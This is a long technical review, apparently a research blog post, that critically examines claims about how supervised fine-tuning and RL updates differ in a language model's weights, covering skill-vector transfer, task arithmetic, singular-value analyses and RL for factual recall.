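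With one passage, the skill vector added 17.2 points and beat SEAL by 9.9. Wang concludes in a blog post that RL skills matter more than better SFT data. That holds for one passage, but with more passages, better data from GPT-4.1 did as well as the skill vector or slightly better. The vector's contribution also shrank, to 8.1 points with 200 passages and 5.8 with 2,067. If the vector worked independently of the facts, it should have added about the same amount each time. The comparison is imperfect because the single-passage models used LoRA and the others used full fine-tuning, but the cosines would not have predicted the decline.

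Tang and colleagues tested the vector on 50 LooGLE documents that they had not used to extract it. SFT alone scored 30.1%. Adding the one-round vector raised the score to 35.0%, and the two-round vector raised it to 38.1%.

For ToolBench, the vector was extracted from tools about movies and added to models that had learned the documentation for 20 other categories of tools. The models saw only the tools' names in the prompt and had to recall their parameters. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, with a gain in all 20 categories. Some categories are tiny. SMS has three test queries, and the results are averages over three runs, so its rise from 0% to 11.1% is equivalent to one success in nine attempts. The consistency is still impressive, because gains in all 20 categories would have a chance of about one in a million if each were equally likely to go up or down. It is less clear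 which skills the vector added. The RL reward included points for calls that worked and for finishing properly, and penalties for bad formatting and invented tool names, so some of the improvement may come from using the interface more correctly.

The transferred vector is most usefully compared with RL on the target documents. On ten LooGLE documents, SFT alone scored 32.9%. Adding GRPO on each document raised this to 38.2% after 25 steps, 44.0% after 75 and 46.2% after 100. The 100 steps took 91 minutes per document on eight A100 GPUs. The transferred vector scored 44.6% with no RL on the target documents. Its gain over SFT alone was 88% of the gain from 100 steps of GRPO, although accuracy from target RL was still rising when the runs stopped. Most of what the model learned from RL in this setting evidently wasn't tied to particular documents.

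### Two sets of facts are nearly orthogonal too

The transfers worked, but it is less certain that orthogonality explains why. Two SFT updates have a cosine of 0.031, or an angle of 88.2°, so only about 0.1% of the squared length of either update lies along the other. If an angle of 90.1° is enough to keep facts and skills from interfering, an angle of 88.2° should work almost as well for two sets of facts, in which case the distinction between facts and skills has no special role in preventing interference.

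The contrast in the controls is still real, since 0.031 is about 17 times 0.0018. But it comes from a small component that two otherwise orthogonal updates share, and the shared format of their training data could explain this overlap.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports very different controls. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA on maths, science, code and logic, the cosines between SFT updates had magnitudes between 0.1 and 1, while those between RL updates were around $10^{-5}$. Tang and colleagues compared two RL runs that both taught the model to answer questions about a document from memory, which may be why their updates overlapped. RL updates for different skills may be as orthogonal to one another as they are to updates that teach facts. That would help a developer who wants to add many updates together, but it wouldn't support the idea that skills and knowledge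 have separate regions.

Low cosines between updates are common among fine-tuned models generally. *DivMerge* (2025) describes values near zero as typical of the model-merging literature, which mostly concerns supervised training. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, updates from training on the same task in different languages had comparatively low similarity.

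Tang and colleagues' design also ties content to method, because facts always came by SFT and skills by RL. They call the result "a genuine property of the Knowledge-Skill decomposition" when discussing the SFT controls, but "a property of the SFT vs. RL optimization regimes themselves" after the cross-document comparison. These are different claims, and separating them would take crossed experiments that they didn't run. The SFT content wasn't purely factual either. For LooGLE, SFT ended with question-answer pairs, so it had already begun to teach the skill that RL then improved.

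The order of the stages also matters. RL started from the SFT weights, after SFT had already lowered the loss on the documents. Moving further in the same direction would probably have gained little, so the RL update was less likely to follow it. The cross-document pairs don't remove this problem, because each RL run still followed SFT on data in the same format. But the order can't be the whole explanation, since two RL updates that started from different SFT models still shared a component. Running SFT and RL separately from the same original weights would give a cleaner comparison.

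### Where the proof stops

The proof depends on isotropic inputs, meaning inputs that vary equally in every direction, but inputs in real transformers aren't isotropic. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, even orthogonal updates can produce strongly aligned outputs. The proof would have two other gaps even if the inputs were isotropic.

For the overlap between the fact and skill updates to stay small on each input, the updates must spread their strength over many directions. The LoRA that stored a single SQuAD passage had rank 32. If the skill vector wrote its output along the same 32 directions, with equal strength in each, the overlap on a typical input would be about $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, on a scale where 1 means identical, though the average over all inputs could still be zero. If a few directions dominated, the typical overlap would be higher.

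The other gap is that the proof treats each matrix separately. Inside one matrix, updates never disturb each other, whatever the angle between them, because $x(W+A+B)=xW+xA+xB$. Interaction begins when the output reaches later layers. Take two matrices in a row and leave out everything nonlinear. If RL changes the first by $B_1$ and SFT changes the second by $A_2$, the result is

$$x(W_1+B_1)(W_2+A_2)=xW_1W_2+xB_1W_2+xW_1A_2+xB_1A_2.$$

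The last term appears only when both updates are applied. It can help or harm, and its size depends on how $B_1$ aligns with $A_2$. The reported cosines compare $A_1$ with $B_1$ and $A_2$ with $B_2$, so they give no information about this term. If the RL update is small, the term will usually be small too, so the two updates can coexist without any special choice of direction.

### Why the order of training matters

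Tang and colleagues also tested independence directly by adding the skill vector $v$ either before or after SFT on the target documents. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $F$ the update from SFT. If $F$ were the same whether or not the model already contained $v$, both orders would end at the same weights, $\theta_0+F+v$, and the scores would be equal.

The order of the two updates affected the score. On the same ten LooGLE documents, SFT alone scored 32.9%, adding the vector after SFT gave 44.6%, and adding it before SFT gave 36.5%, which is a loss of more than two thirds of the benefit. In another version, the complete source model was fine-tuned on the target documents after RL. It scored 30.3%, slightly below SFT alone, though this model also contained the update from the source documents. With only ten documents, that 2.6-point gap could be noise, but the 8-point gap between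 the two orders is less likely to be.

Tang and colleagues suggest that later SFT shifts the weights and leaves the earlier skill misaligned. This result doesn't undermine their recipe, which adds the skill last. But the result means that SFT from $\theta_0+v$ produces a different update from SFT from $\theta_0$, so the two kinds of learning interact during training, which can happen even when the finished updates are orthogonal.

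Differences in size may explain how SFT could damage a skill while staying almost orthogonal to it. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, SFT updates had an average length of 7.4 and RL updates 0.03, a ratio of about 250. At that ratio, an SFT update with a cosine of only −0.004 to the skill vector would move the weights back along that vector by its full length. An RL update with the same cosine to the SFT update would cancel only about 0.002% of it, so near-orthogonality protects the SFT update far better than the RL update.

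We don't know whether this happened in Tang and colleagues' model. They report cosines but no lengths, and a ratio from a smaller model trained with LoRA may not carry over. Their learning rates do suggest it, since they were $10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ in the two phases of LooGLE SFT and only $10^{-6}$ in RL. One could check by taking the update from SFT that started with the vector already in place and measuring its component along $v$.

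### Earlier transfers by subtraction

Researchers were adding and subtracting weights to move abilities between models before PaST. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues defined a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image-classification tasks. When they added the vectors for two tasks to the original model, it reached on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned on those tasks. With all eight vectors, it reached 91.2%.

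They noticed that vectors from different tasks were nearly orthogonal, with higher cosines between related tasks such as two kinds of digit recognition. They speculated that near-orthogonality allows the vectors to combine with little interference. Tang and colleagues based a method on this conjecture.

Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors with random vectors of the same size. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting a task's vector cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector left the target task at 60.9% and also brought ImageNet to 72.9%. The task vector's direction therefore explains why the model lost the target ability. Its size is enough to explain why the model kept its other abilities, since a random vector of that size spared them equally well. Ilharco and colleagues also found that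 task vectors combine less well when trained with high learning rates, which tend to produce larger updates.

The closest predecessor of PaST is *Reasoning Vectors*, by Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025). They took two Qwen2.5 models trained on the same data from GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, one with SFT and the other with GRPO. They subtracted the SFT weights from the GRPO weights and added the difference to the instruction-tuned model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 45.1% to 47.7% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 55.3% to 58.9% in the 7-billion one. The larger gains they report, of about 5 points, also include the effect of a "think step by step" instruction that the baseline didn't have. Every result comes from a single run.

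When they subtracted the vector instead of adding it, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 33.4%. They treat this as proof that the vector contains reasoning ability, but they didn't compare it with a random vector, and almost any large enough change lowers accuracy. The gains from addition are better evidence, because a random change would rarely improve a model. Even so, the vector may combine two updates. Tang and colleagues describe the SFT and GRPO models as parallel branches from a common starting point. If so, the vector is the RL update minus the SFT update, and adding it also reverses whatever SFT did.

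Zbeeb and colleagues rely on linear mode connectivity rather than orthogonality. Linear mode connectivity is the observation that the loss often stays low along a straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same weights. This supports mixing the two models, but it doesn't guarantee that adding their difference to a third model will improve it.

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, had already combined new documents with a transferred ability in three model families: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They subtracted each pretrained model from its instruction-tuned version, trained the pretrained model on recent news with a relative of LoRA, and then added the difference back. When Llama-3 was asked closed-book questions about the news, its responses contained the reference answer 19% of the time for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, 22% after training that model directly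 on the news, and 27% with the transfer. On unrelated general-knowledge questions, direct training cut Llama-3's score from 34% to 22%, but the transfer kept it at 34%. Mistral's score on the unrelated questions fell from 22% to 13% with direct training and was 23% with the transfer. Gemma's score did not fall with direct training, and the transfer raised it from 12% to 17%.

Here, too, documents did less damage when the other ability came last. But the update that Fleshman and Van Durme transferred combined RL with other training. Meta had made the Llama-3 version with a mixture of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Rather than assume that this update was orthogonal to the document update, they expected interference and reduced it by scaling both updates down, usually by half. Even without new documents, Llama-3 answered general-knowledge questions better when its instruction-tuning update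 was scaled down. Some of the advantage over direct training may therefore come from the scaling.

These experiments are the closest to a replication on other models, but none of them measures what Tang and colleagues measured. PaST has results only for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and Tang and colleagues list other model sizes and architectures as future work.

### What a successful addition proves

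A successful transfer does show that a developer can improve a model that has learned one set of documents by adding the weight difference from RL on another set. The comparison with target RL shows that the gain can be most of what RL on the model's own documents would have given. Adding the weight difference also can't have destroyed many of the stored facts, or closed-book accuracy would have fallen.

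This result doesn't establish that the vector's direction preserved the facts, because Tang and colleagues didn't test rotated copies of $v$. Those would have shown whether its small size was enough to preserve them, whatever its direction. Accuracy on closed-book questions can also miss damage. If the vector erased 5% of the new facts but helped the model retrieve a third more of the rest, accuracy would rise sharply despite the loss.

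The SQuAD results also leave out a test of the original model with the skill vector but no SFT on the passages. The original model could already answer about a third of the questions, presumably from pretraining. The vector may have helped it recall more of this older knowledge, in which case part of the 17-point gain is unrelated to the new passages. The grading also casts doubt on the gain. GPT-4.1 both supplied the reward during RL and graded the test, with instructions to accept additional information that didn't contradict the reference answer. In the example about EU law, the prompt asked for a direct and concise answer, but the model with the skill vector wrote more than a hundred words, including the right answer and a muddled account of the standards that Directives set. RL may have partly taught the model to include more information in its answers.

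Research on model merging gives mixed evidence on whether angles between updates predict interference. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) finds that adding task vectors works well for unrelated tasks. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) trains image models with a penalty that makes their task vectors more orthogonal, and credits this with reducing interference. But a training penalty can also change other properties of a model, so the angle may not be what reduced the interference.

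Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, tested the prediction more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on eight language tasks, merged all 28 pairs with five different methods, and looked for measures that correlated with the loss of accuracy. The cosine between the updates did not correlate significantly with the loss under any method, but the distance between the two models' internal vectors on the same inputs did under four of the five. Twenty-eight pairs are too few to rule out a weak effect of the cosine, and all the updates came from supervised training. Still, the result favours comparing how updates change a model's internal vectors on real inputs over comparing the updates themselves.

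*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that task arithmetic requires only weight disentanglement, which means that each added update changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. Weight disentanglement is a property of the function the network computes, and no particular angle between the updates guarantees it.

Facts and skills don't fit this condition well, because a closed-book question needs both at once. According to Tang and colleagues, SFT fails because the model can't retrieve the facts that SFT stores. If the skill vector lets the model retrieve them, the gain comes from an interaction between the two updates, and the skill vector must affect how the model uses the weights in which SFT stored the facts.

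## The view that RL and supervised training take different routes through the weights

Tang and colleagues always taught facts by SFT and skills by RL, so the near-zero cosine between the two kinds of update could come from the training methods alone. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues propose a mechanism that would have this effect. It would keep RL off the principal directions, along which SFT moves, whatever the training taught. They study RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is right. Their SFT models learned reasoning rather than facts, so the contrast they describe is between training methods.

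Zhu and colleagues first observed that five RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-weight model changed many of the same weights, although each run used different data. The changed weights form stripes, mostly along the rows of the Q, K and V matrices and the columns of the O matrices. In one run that they tracked over time, the stripes had appeared by step 240 and were still in the same places at step 1,200. Llama and Mistral models have similar stripes. Because the five runs shared a starting model, the researchers looked for the cause in the pretrained weights.

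### From small steps to small updates

Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. The part called the KL anchor limits how far RL can move the model's outputs in one step. RL reweights answers that the model already gives. If the objective is the reward $R$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the current model $q$, the best possible new distribution is

$$\tilde q(y)\propto q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

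Suppose the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The ideal distribution then gives the right answer 47.5% of the time, and its KL divergence from the current model is 0.12. Zhu and colleagues prove that after a small step toward this ideal, the new model's divergence from the current one is no larger than the ideal's, apart from a vanishing error. Some RL algorithms have no KL penalty, but clipping has a similar effect. If clipping keeps the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one within $1\pm\varepsilon$, the divergence stays on the order of $\varepsilon^2$ for small steps.

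A limit on the outputs also limits the weights. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in each direction. If the divergence is at most $K$ and the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction that the update uses, then

$$\|\Delta\|\lesssim\sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

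With a KL budget of $K=0.001$, the update can be at most 0.045 long in a direction where $\mu$ is 1, but up to 4.5 long where $\mu$ is 0.0001. The same budget therefore allows much longer moves in directions that barely change the outputs.

The same algebra applies to supervised training, where a step with a low learning rate also changes the outputs very little. The methods differ more over a whole run, because SFT can keep pushing the model toward text that it would almost never have produced.

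The model geometry part of the theory concerns where the limited update goes. Zhu and colleagues argue that pretraining leaves a network with some highly sensitive directions, and that updates under a KL limit tend to avoid them. Measuring sensitivity directly would take too much compute, so they use the principal directions as a stand-in, citing earlier experiments in which changing the corresponding weights sharply damaged reasoning. The remaining part, precision, is that the update looks sparse because bf16 rounds away the smallest changes, so weights that RL pushes only weakly appear unchanged.

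If RL steered updates toward insensitive directions, it would differ in kind from a gentle version of SFT. Zhu and colleagues argue that it does, but they don't prove it. A KL limit permits longer moves in insensitive directions but doesn't push the weights there. The gradient may even favour sensitive directions. An on-policy gradient is a weighted average of the vectors $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the Fisher matrix $F$ is the average of their outer products, so the gradient has no component in a direction where $F$ is zero. The Adam optimizer weakens this tendency by evening out the step sizes of individual weights, but nothing in the derivation suggests that Adam reverses it.

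### What the bound on rotation shows

The theorem at this point in *The Path Not Taken* adds the KL limit to the usual bound on rotation:

$$\sin\theta_{\max}\le\frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}\le\frac{\sqrt{2\delta/\mu}}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the KL budget that falls on this matrix. Take a matrix with singular values 10 and 1, and an update whose largest singular value is 0.09. The strongest direction can rotate by an angle with a sine of at most 0.09/9, or 0.01, which is about 0.6°.

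The same bound applies to every update of this size, so it doesn't explain why an RL update would be off-principal. In the example, suppose the whole update strengthens the strongest route, $\Delta W=0.09\,u_1v_1^\top$. The singular value rises from 10 to 10.09 and the singular directions don't rotate, even though the update lies entirely along the principal direction. An update of the same size that connects the strongest route to the weaker one would rotate the strongest direction by about half a degree on one side. Small rotation is therefore evidence that an update is small, but weak evidence about its direction.

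### Singular values before and after training

Zhu and colleagues examined an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that went through SFT and then RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a very long RL run, and two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, one trained by SFT and the other by RL to a similar level on maths. RL left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the principal subspaces only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The same RL pattern appeared in agents trained for web search and software engineering, and in models trained on human preferences with DPO and the related method SimPO. The preference results are hard to explain with the theory, because DPO and SimPO learn from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas the KL anchor relies on fresh samples.

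Update size is a serious confounder in all these comparisons. In the pipelines that Qi and colleagues measured, the RL update was between 0.4% and 17% as long as the combined SFT and RL update. That difference alone could explain the smaller rotation. The 14-billion-weight pair had the same starting point and similar maths scores, but Zhu and colleagues didn't match the update lengths.

Qi and colleagues also dispute that SFT distorts the singular values. They found these values almost unchanged after both kinds of training, with no clear separation between SFT and RL. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Two lists of singular values with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, the figure they report, can still differ by 1.4% of their norm, and scaling all the values together doesn't change the cosine. They report that the larger changes were mostly scaling of this kind, which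 does affect the drift measure in *The Path Not Taken*.

### Does RL avoid changing the singular values?

A follow-up with the same lead author supplies the missing correction for size. Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, divide the change in the singular values by the length of the update:

$$\rho=\frac{\|\sigma(W_{\text{after}})-\sigma(W_{\text{before}})\|_2}{\|\Delta W\|_F}.$$

This ratio, the spectral residual, is the share of the update's length that can't be explained by changing the singular vectors while keeping the singular values fixed. They calculated it for a model trained with more than 3,000 steps of RL and for the SFT stage that produced its starting model. It averaged about 2% for RL and 32% for SFT.

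The low residual does not by itself show that RL avoids changing the singular values, because a random update would also have a low residual. To a first approximation, when an update is written in the singular directions of the original matrix, only its diagonal entries change the singular values. A random update to a 3584 × 3584 matrix has 0.03% of its squared length in those entries, which gives a residual of about 1.7%.

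*ISO* makes this comparison for each matrix by dividing the diagonal's share of the squared length by the share expected by chance. An undirected update would give a value of 1, and a value far below 1 would show that training avoids changing the singular values. The averages for different types of matrix were between 1.02 and 1.35 for RL, and between 89 and 1,364 for SFT. The contrast remained when both kinds of training started from the same model. In a pair of models derived from Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were between 1.4 and 3.2 for RL, and between 117 and 4,810 for SFT.

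RL therefore changes the singular values slightly more than an undirected update of the same size would. *ISO* distinguishes "proximity" from "preference". The singular values stay close to their old values, but there is no sign of a preference for keeping them there. This removes one of the main reasons to think that the pretrained matrix steers RL. RL and SFT still differ, but SFT's behavior is now what needs explaining, because SFT puts far more of its update into strengthening and weakening existing routes than chance would predict.

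It is uncertain how far ordinary SFT does this, because both SFT models in *ISO* were distilled, meaning they were trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The smaller one was also the only model studied by Qi and colleagues that lost much of its maths ability when they removed the diagonal. Apart from that model and one other, the diagonal held at most 1.1% of the squared length of any update they studied. A residual of 32% corresponds to about 10% of the squared length.

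The diagonal test also leaves part of the original claim open, because RL could change the singular values at the chance rate and still avoid the entries that connect strong routes to one another. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, measured how well updates from LoRA trained with RL aligned with the strongest and the weakest directions of the original weights. The two alignments were equal, at 0.15 in a Llama model and 0.18 in a Qwen model. They would differ if RL steered updates away from the strong directions. However, LoRA may behave differently from training all the weights.

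RL updates evidently have plenty of structure, even if their diagonals look ordinary. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that they have one very large singular value, followed by a quick drop and then a steady decline. The improvement in reasoning comes mainly from the leading component. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that updates from full RL had a few strong directions, unlike noise. So far, however, this structure shows no special tendency to preserve the weights' singular values.

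This offers a simpler explanation for the cosines Tang and colleagues measured. If an RL update is unrelated to the directions SFT used, chance alone will put the cosine between them near zero, without any steering.

### Which ingredient of RL makes the difference?

On the KL-anchor account, the two methods differ because RL uses on-policy sampling. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the ingredients of RL separately by training eight Llama and Qwen models on maths with LoRA and turning SFT into GRPO one change at a time. Replacing the reference solutions with the model's own correct answers made little qualitative difference. But subtracting the group's average reward, which also gives wrong answers a negative weight, concentrated the update's strength in fewer directions at every learning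 rate, and at low learning rates it made those directions rotate faster than under SFT. Switching from stored answers to freshly sampled ones and adding the rest of GRPO changed little more.

Liu and colleagues measured the shape of the LoRA update and how its direction changed during training, but not its position relative to the pretrained matrix, so their result doesn't directly test the claim about principal directions. It does show that some differences between SFT and RL updates appear without fresh sampling, and therefore without the on-policy steps that the KL anchor depends on.

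### Which positions RL changes

Zhu and colleagues also examined individual weights, not just whole directions. RL changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more weights of small magnitude. When they excluded principal weights that were also small, the overlap between the principal weights and the weights RL changed fell further.

Rounding alone could produce the same pattern. In bf16, adding 0.0001 changes a stored weight of 0.01 but leaves a weight of 0.1 unchanged. Principal weights tend to be large, so an undirected update would seem to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues reply that the training software keeps its running totals in fp32, so bf16 precision amplifies a bias that already exists. Using fp32 does prevent small steps from being lost during training, but their overlap test still compares the final weights in bf16.

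They also tried to show that the pretrained weights cause the pattern, by rearranging some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. In attention, they multiplied the value matrix by a rotation $R$ and undid it in the output matrix:

$$W_V'=W_VR,\qquad W_O'=R^\top W_O,\qquad W_V'W_O'=W_VW_O.$$

The rotation changes the numbers in these matrices without changing what the model computes. The researchers rotated two layers this way, and in one of them also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units into which attention is divided. They then compared the positions that RL changed with those it changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

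This is good evidence that the positions depend on the weights and not only on the training data. It is weaker evidence for steering, because a rotation preserves the structure that supposedly steers the update. $W_VR$ has the same singular values as $W_V$, and its singular vectors have rotated with it. Under plain gradient descent the update would also rotate, from $\Delta W_V$ to $\Delta W_VR$, which has the same effect on the model but different entries. Shuffling the heads shows the problem more plainly. If head 3 moves to position 7, its update moves there too, so the two runs disagree when compared by position. The overlap should therefore collapse whether or not RL avoids principal directions. It would be more informative to rotate the update back before comparing it, or to check whether it avoids the principal directions of the altered matrix.

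### Training only some of the weights

If RL works outside the principal directions, it should lose little when those directions are unavailable. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running RL on a 1.5-billion-weight model with some of its weights frozen. The table gives average percentage accuracy on four maths benchmarks.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | 320 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
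| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random choice | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half of the weights did better than training the principal half by about 1.5 points both times, as the theory predicts. After 500 steps, it also matched training a random 74% of the weights. But the effect is modest, and the size of the weights may matter as much as whether they are principal. Training only the small weights came within a point of training all of them.

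The model's outputs drifted from their starting point most slowly when only the principal weights could change. Zhu and colleagues read this as a sign of blocked learning, but it fits the theory poorly, because they had chosen principal weights as a stand-in for sensitive directions, in which a small change should have a large effect on the outputs. If the model runs in bf16 during training, rounding may again be responsible, since small changes to large weights would often have no effect until they had built up.

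### LoRA, PiSSA and GeoRA

PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, allows a more direct test. Ordinary LoRA starts with an adapter that adds nothing to the weight matrix. PiSSA moves the components with the largest singular values from the matrix into the adapter and freezes the rest, so training begins in the principal directions. According to Zhu and colleagues, the Thinking Machines report on LoRA suggested that such variants might improve RL further, whereas Zhu and colleagues' own theory implied the opposite.

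Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using several learning rates and, for Qwen, three adapter ranks. PiSSA had no clear advantage over LoRA in 200 steps, and at higher learning rates its accuracy often collapsed early. They conclude that RL becomes unstable when its updates are forced into principal directions.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which compares more than twelve methods, reports instability or collapse for both PiSSA and MiLoRA. That explanation alone would predict that MiLoRA does well, because it starts from the weakest directions. Liu and colleagues review two possible reasons for the failures. The first is that updates can drift toward the principal subspaces even when they start from minor ones, as earlier work on MiLoRA observed. The second is that both methods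 scale the adapter's starting values by singular values. PiSSA's starting values are large, and because the adapter is a product of two matrices, a small change to one is multiplied by the large entries of the other. PiSSA would then take bigger steps than LoRA at the same learning rate, which could cause the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues built GeoRA on the theory in *The Path Not Taken*. GeoRA keeps the entries of a weight matrix that are among the smallest 20%, either in the matrix itself or in its reconstruction from its strongest singular directions, and sets the others to zero. It then starts a LoRA adapter from the strongest singular directions of the result and freezes the rest of the original matrix. The team trained two models of about 8 billion weights on maths with GRPO. The results below are averages over four benchmarks, in per cent.

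| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.5 | 16.5 |
| All weights | 33.8 | 24.4 |
| Selected weights only, no adapter | 33.1 | 23.9 |
| LoRA | 31.4 | 21.7 |
| MiLoRA | 31.9 | 22.4 |
| PiSSA | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| GeoRA | 34.0 | 24.5 |

GeoRA matched full training while updating about 0.5% as many weights. It also beat LoRA by 1.7 points on medical questions, and by 0.6 points on coding with a 32-billion-weight model. But its success doesn't confirm the theory, because PiSSA, which trains the directions that RL supposedly avoids, beat LoRA and MiLoRA on both models. However, PiSSA collapsed when Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model at a high learning rate, so its weakness seems to be instability under large steps rather than an inability to learn through principal directions.

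The ablations support the same conclusion. GeoRA averaged 25.4% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.6% when it started from random directions and 23.4% when it started from the weakest directions of the selected part. Avoiding strong directions is evidently not enough, and within the selected part the strongest directions work best. Zhang and colleagues also report that GeoRA causes less forgetting than full training on tasks outside maths. That comparison needs checking because, for both models, they list identical scores to two decimals for the original and fully trained versions on three of the five tests.

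Their measurements also cast doubt on the idea that RL naturally preserves the spectrum. LoRA changed the singular values by 21–24% of their length and GeoRA by about 9%. In the long RL run that *ISO* analysed, the equivalent figure was about 0.01%. Even in the distilled 14-billion-weight model, SFT changed most types of matrix by only about 1%. If these figures are comparable, the same kind of reward can produce very different amounts of drift, depending on the step size and whether training uses an adapter.

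### Keeping the singular values fixed

*ISO* tests whether RL needs to change the singular values. When the researchers restored the original singular values in an RL-trained model but kept its new singular vectors, the model retained most of its gains. Training only the singular values brought little improvement. SFT seems to behave similarly in most cases. Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part from 25 updates that had improved maths scores, ten of them from SFT, and the model stayed within 4.3 points of its full score in all but one case. Being able to reuse the original singular values therefore doesn't distinguish RL from SFT.

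It can still be useful in practice. *ISO* merges RL specialists by combining the changes to their singular vectors while keeping the singular values of their common starting model. With specialists in coding, tool use and long-context memory, the merged model averaged 63.8% on ten measures, compared with 62.9% for the best competing method, 61.9% for simply adding the scaled updates, and 60.8% for the best single specialist. All three specialists were trained with RL, so these results don't show how well an RL update would combine with one that stores facts.

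The same idea led to an optimizer that trains the singular vectors directly. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached 47.0% on maths after 400 steps, compared with 44.8% for the best run with AdamW, a standard optimizer. It passed AdamW's final accuracy by step 260. These figures correct an earlier version of the paper, in which the new optimizer had a learning-rate adjustment that AdamW lacked. But the gain probably doesn't come from keeping the singular values fixed. Pion, another optimizer that fixes them, did worse than the best AdamW runs. And when the researchers let the singular values change in a smaller model, while still training the singular vectors directly, accuracy was almost the same (29.6% compared with 29.4%).

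## The view that facts and skills share the same weights

The experiments so far mostly used SFT for facts and RL for skills. When researchers instead apply RL to simple factual questions, where there is no reasoning to learn, models answer many more of them correctly, including questions about facts that never came up in training. If RL does this by changing the weights that hold the facts, there is no clean boundary between facts and skills, but there may still be one if RL only changes how the model looks facts up.

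### Storing a fact and reaching it

A simplified memory shows why these two possibilities are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a matrix $M$ stores each fact as a key $k_i$, the pattern that identifies the fact, paired with a vector $a_i$ that points to the answer. A query $q$ then produces

$$qM=\sum_i s_i\,(q\cdot k_i)\,a_i,\qquad M=\sum_i s_i\,k_i^\top a_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of fact $i$. Weights in earlier layers turn the wording of a question into the query.

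Suppose two facts have orthogonal keys and a strength of 1, and a question about fact 1 produces a query that overlaps 0.6 with the key of fact 1 and 0.8 with the key of fact 2. The model gives the wrong answer, although $M$ contains the right one. Training could fix this without changing $M$, by changing the earlier weights so that the overlaps become 0.8 and 0.6. It could also raise $s_1$ to 1.5, so that the right answer scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8. This adds $0.5\,k_1^\top a_1$ to $M$, which has a cosine of 1 with the update that stored the fact.

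The model's answer to this question is the same either way. On other questions, strengthening fact 1 doesn't help the model retrieve facts with orthogonal keys, while a better way of forming queries can help it retrieve many facts at once. If $s_1$ is zero, no query can retrieve fact 1.

Calderon and colleagues found that in the strongest models, the share of facts encoded was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Models also had trouble with questions that reversed the direction of the source text, but when given a list of choices, they answered these as accurately as direct questions. Larger models encoded more facts but did not necessarily recall a larger share of them. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has not encoded the fact.

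### RL on questions with nothing to reason about

Yang and colleagues tested whether RL can improve recall itself. They asked models questions that each required a single fact, gave them no source text, and told them to reply with a single entity and no reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with GRPO on up to 10,000 questions, making eight passes through the data and sampling five answers per question on each pass.

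They also removed test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question. This cut 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| SFT on the reference answers | 51.8 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
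| DPO | 52.4 | 22.9 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 53.7 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| RL | 59.9 | 34.1 | 22.3 | 3.9 |

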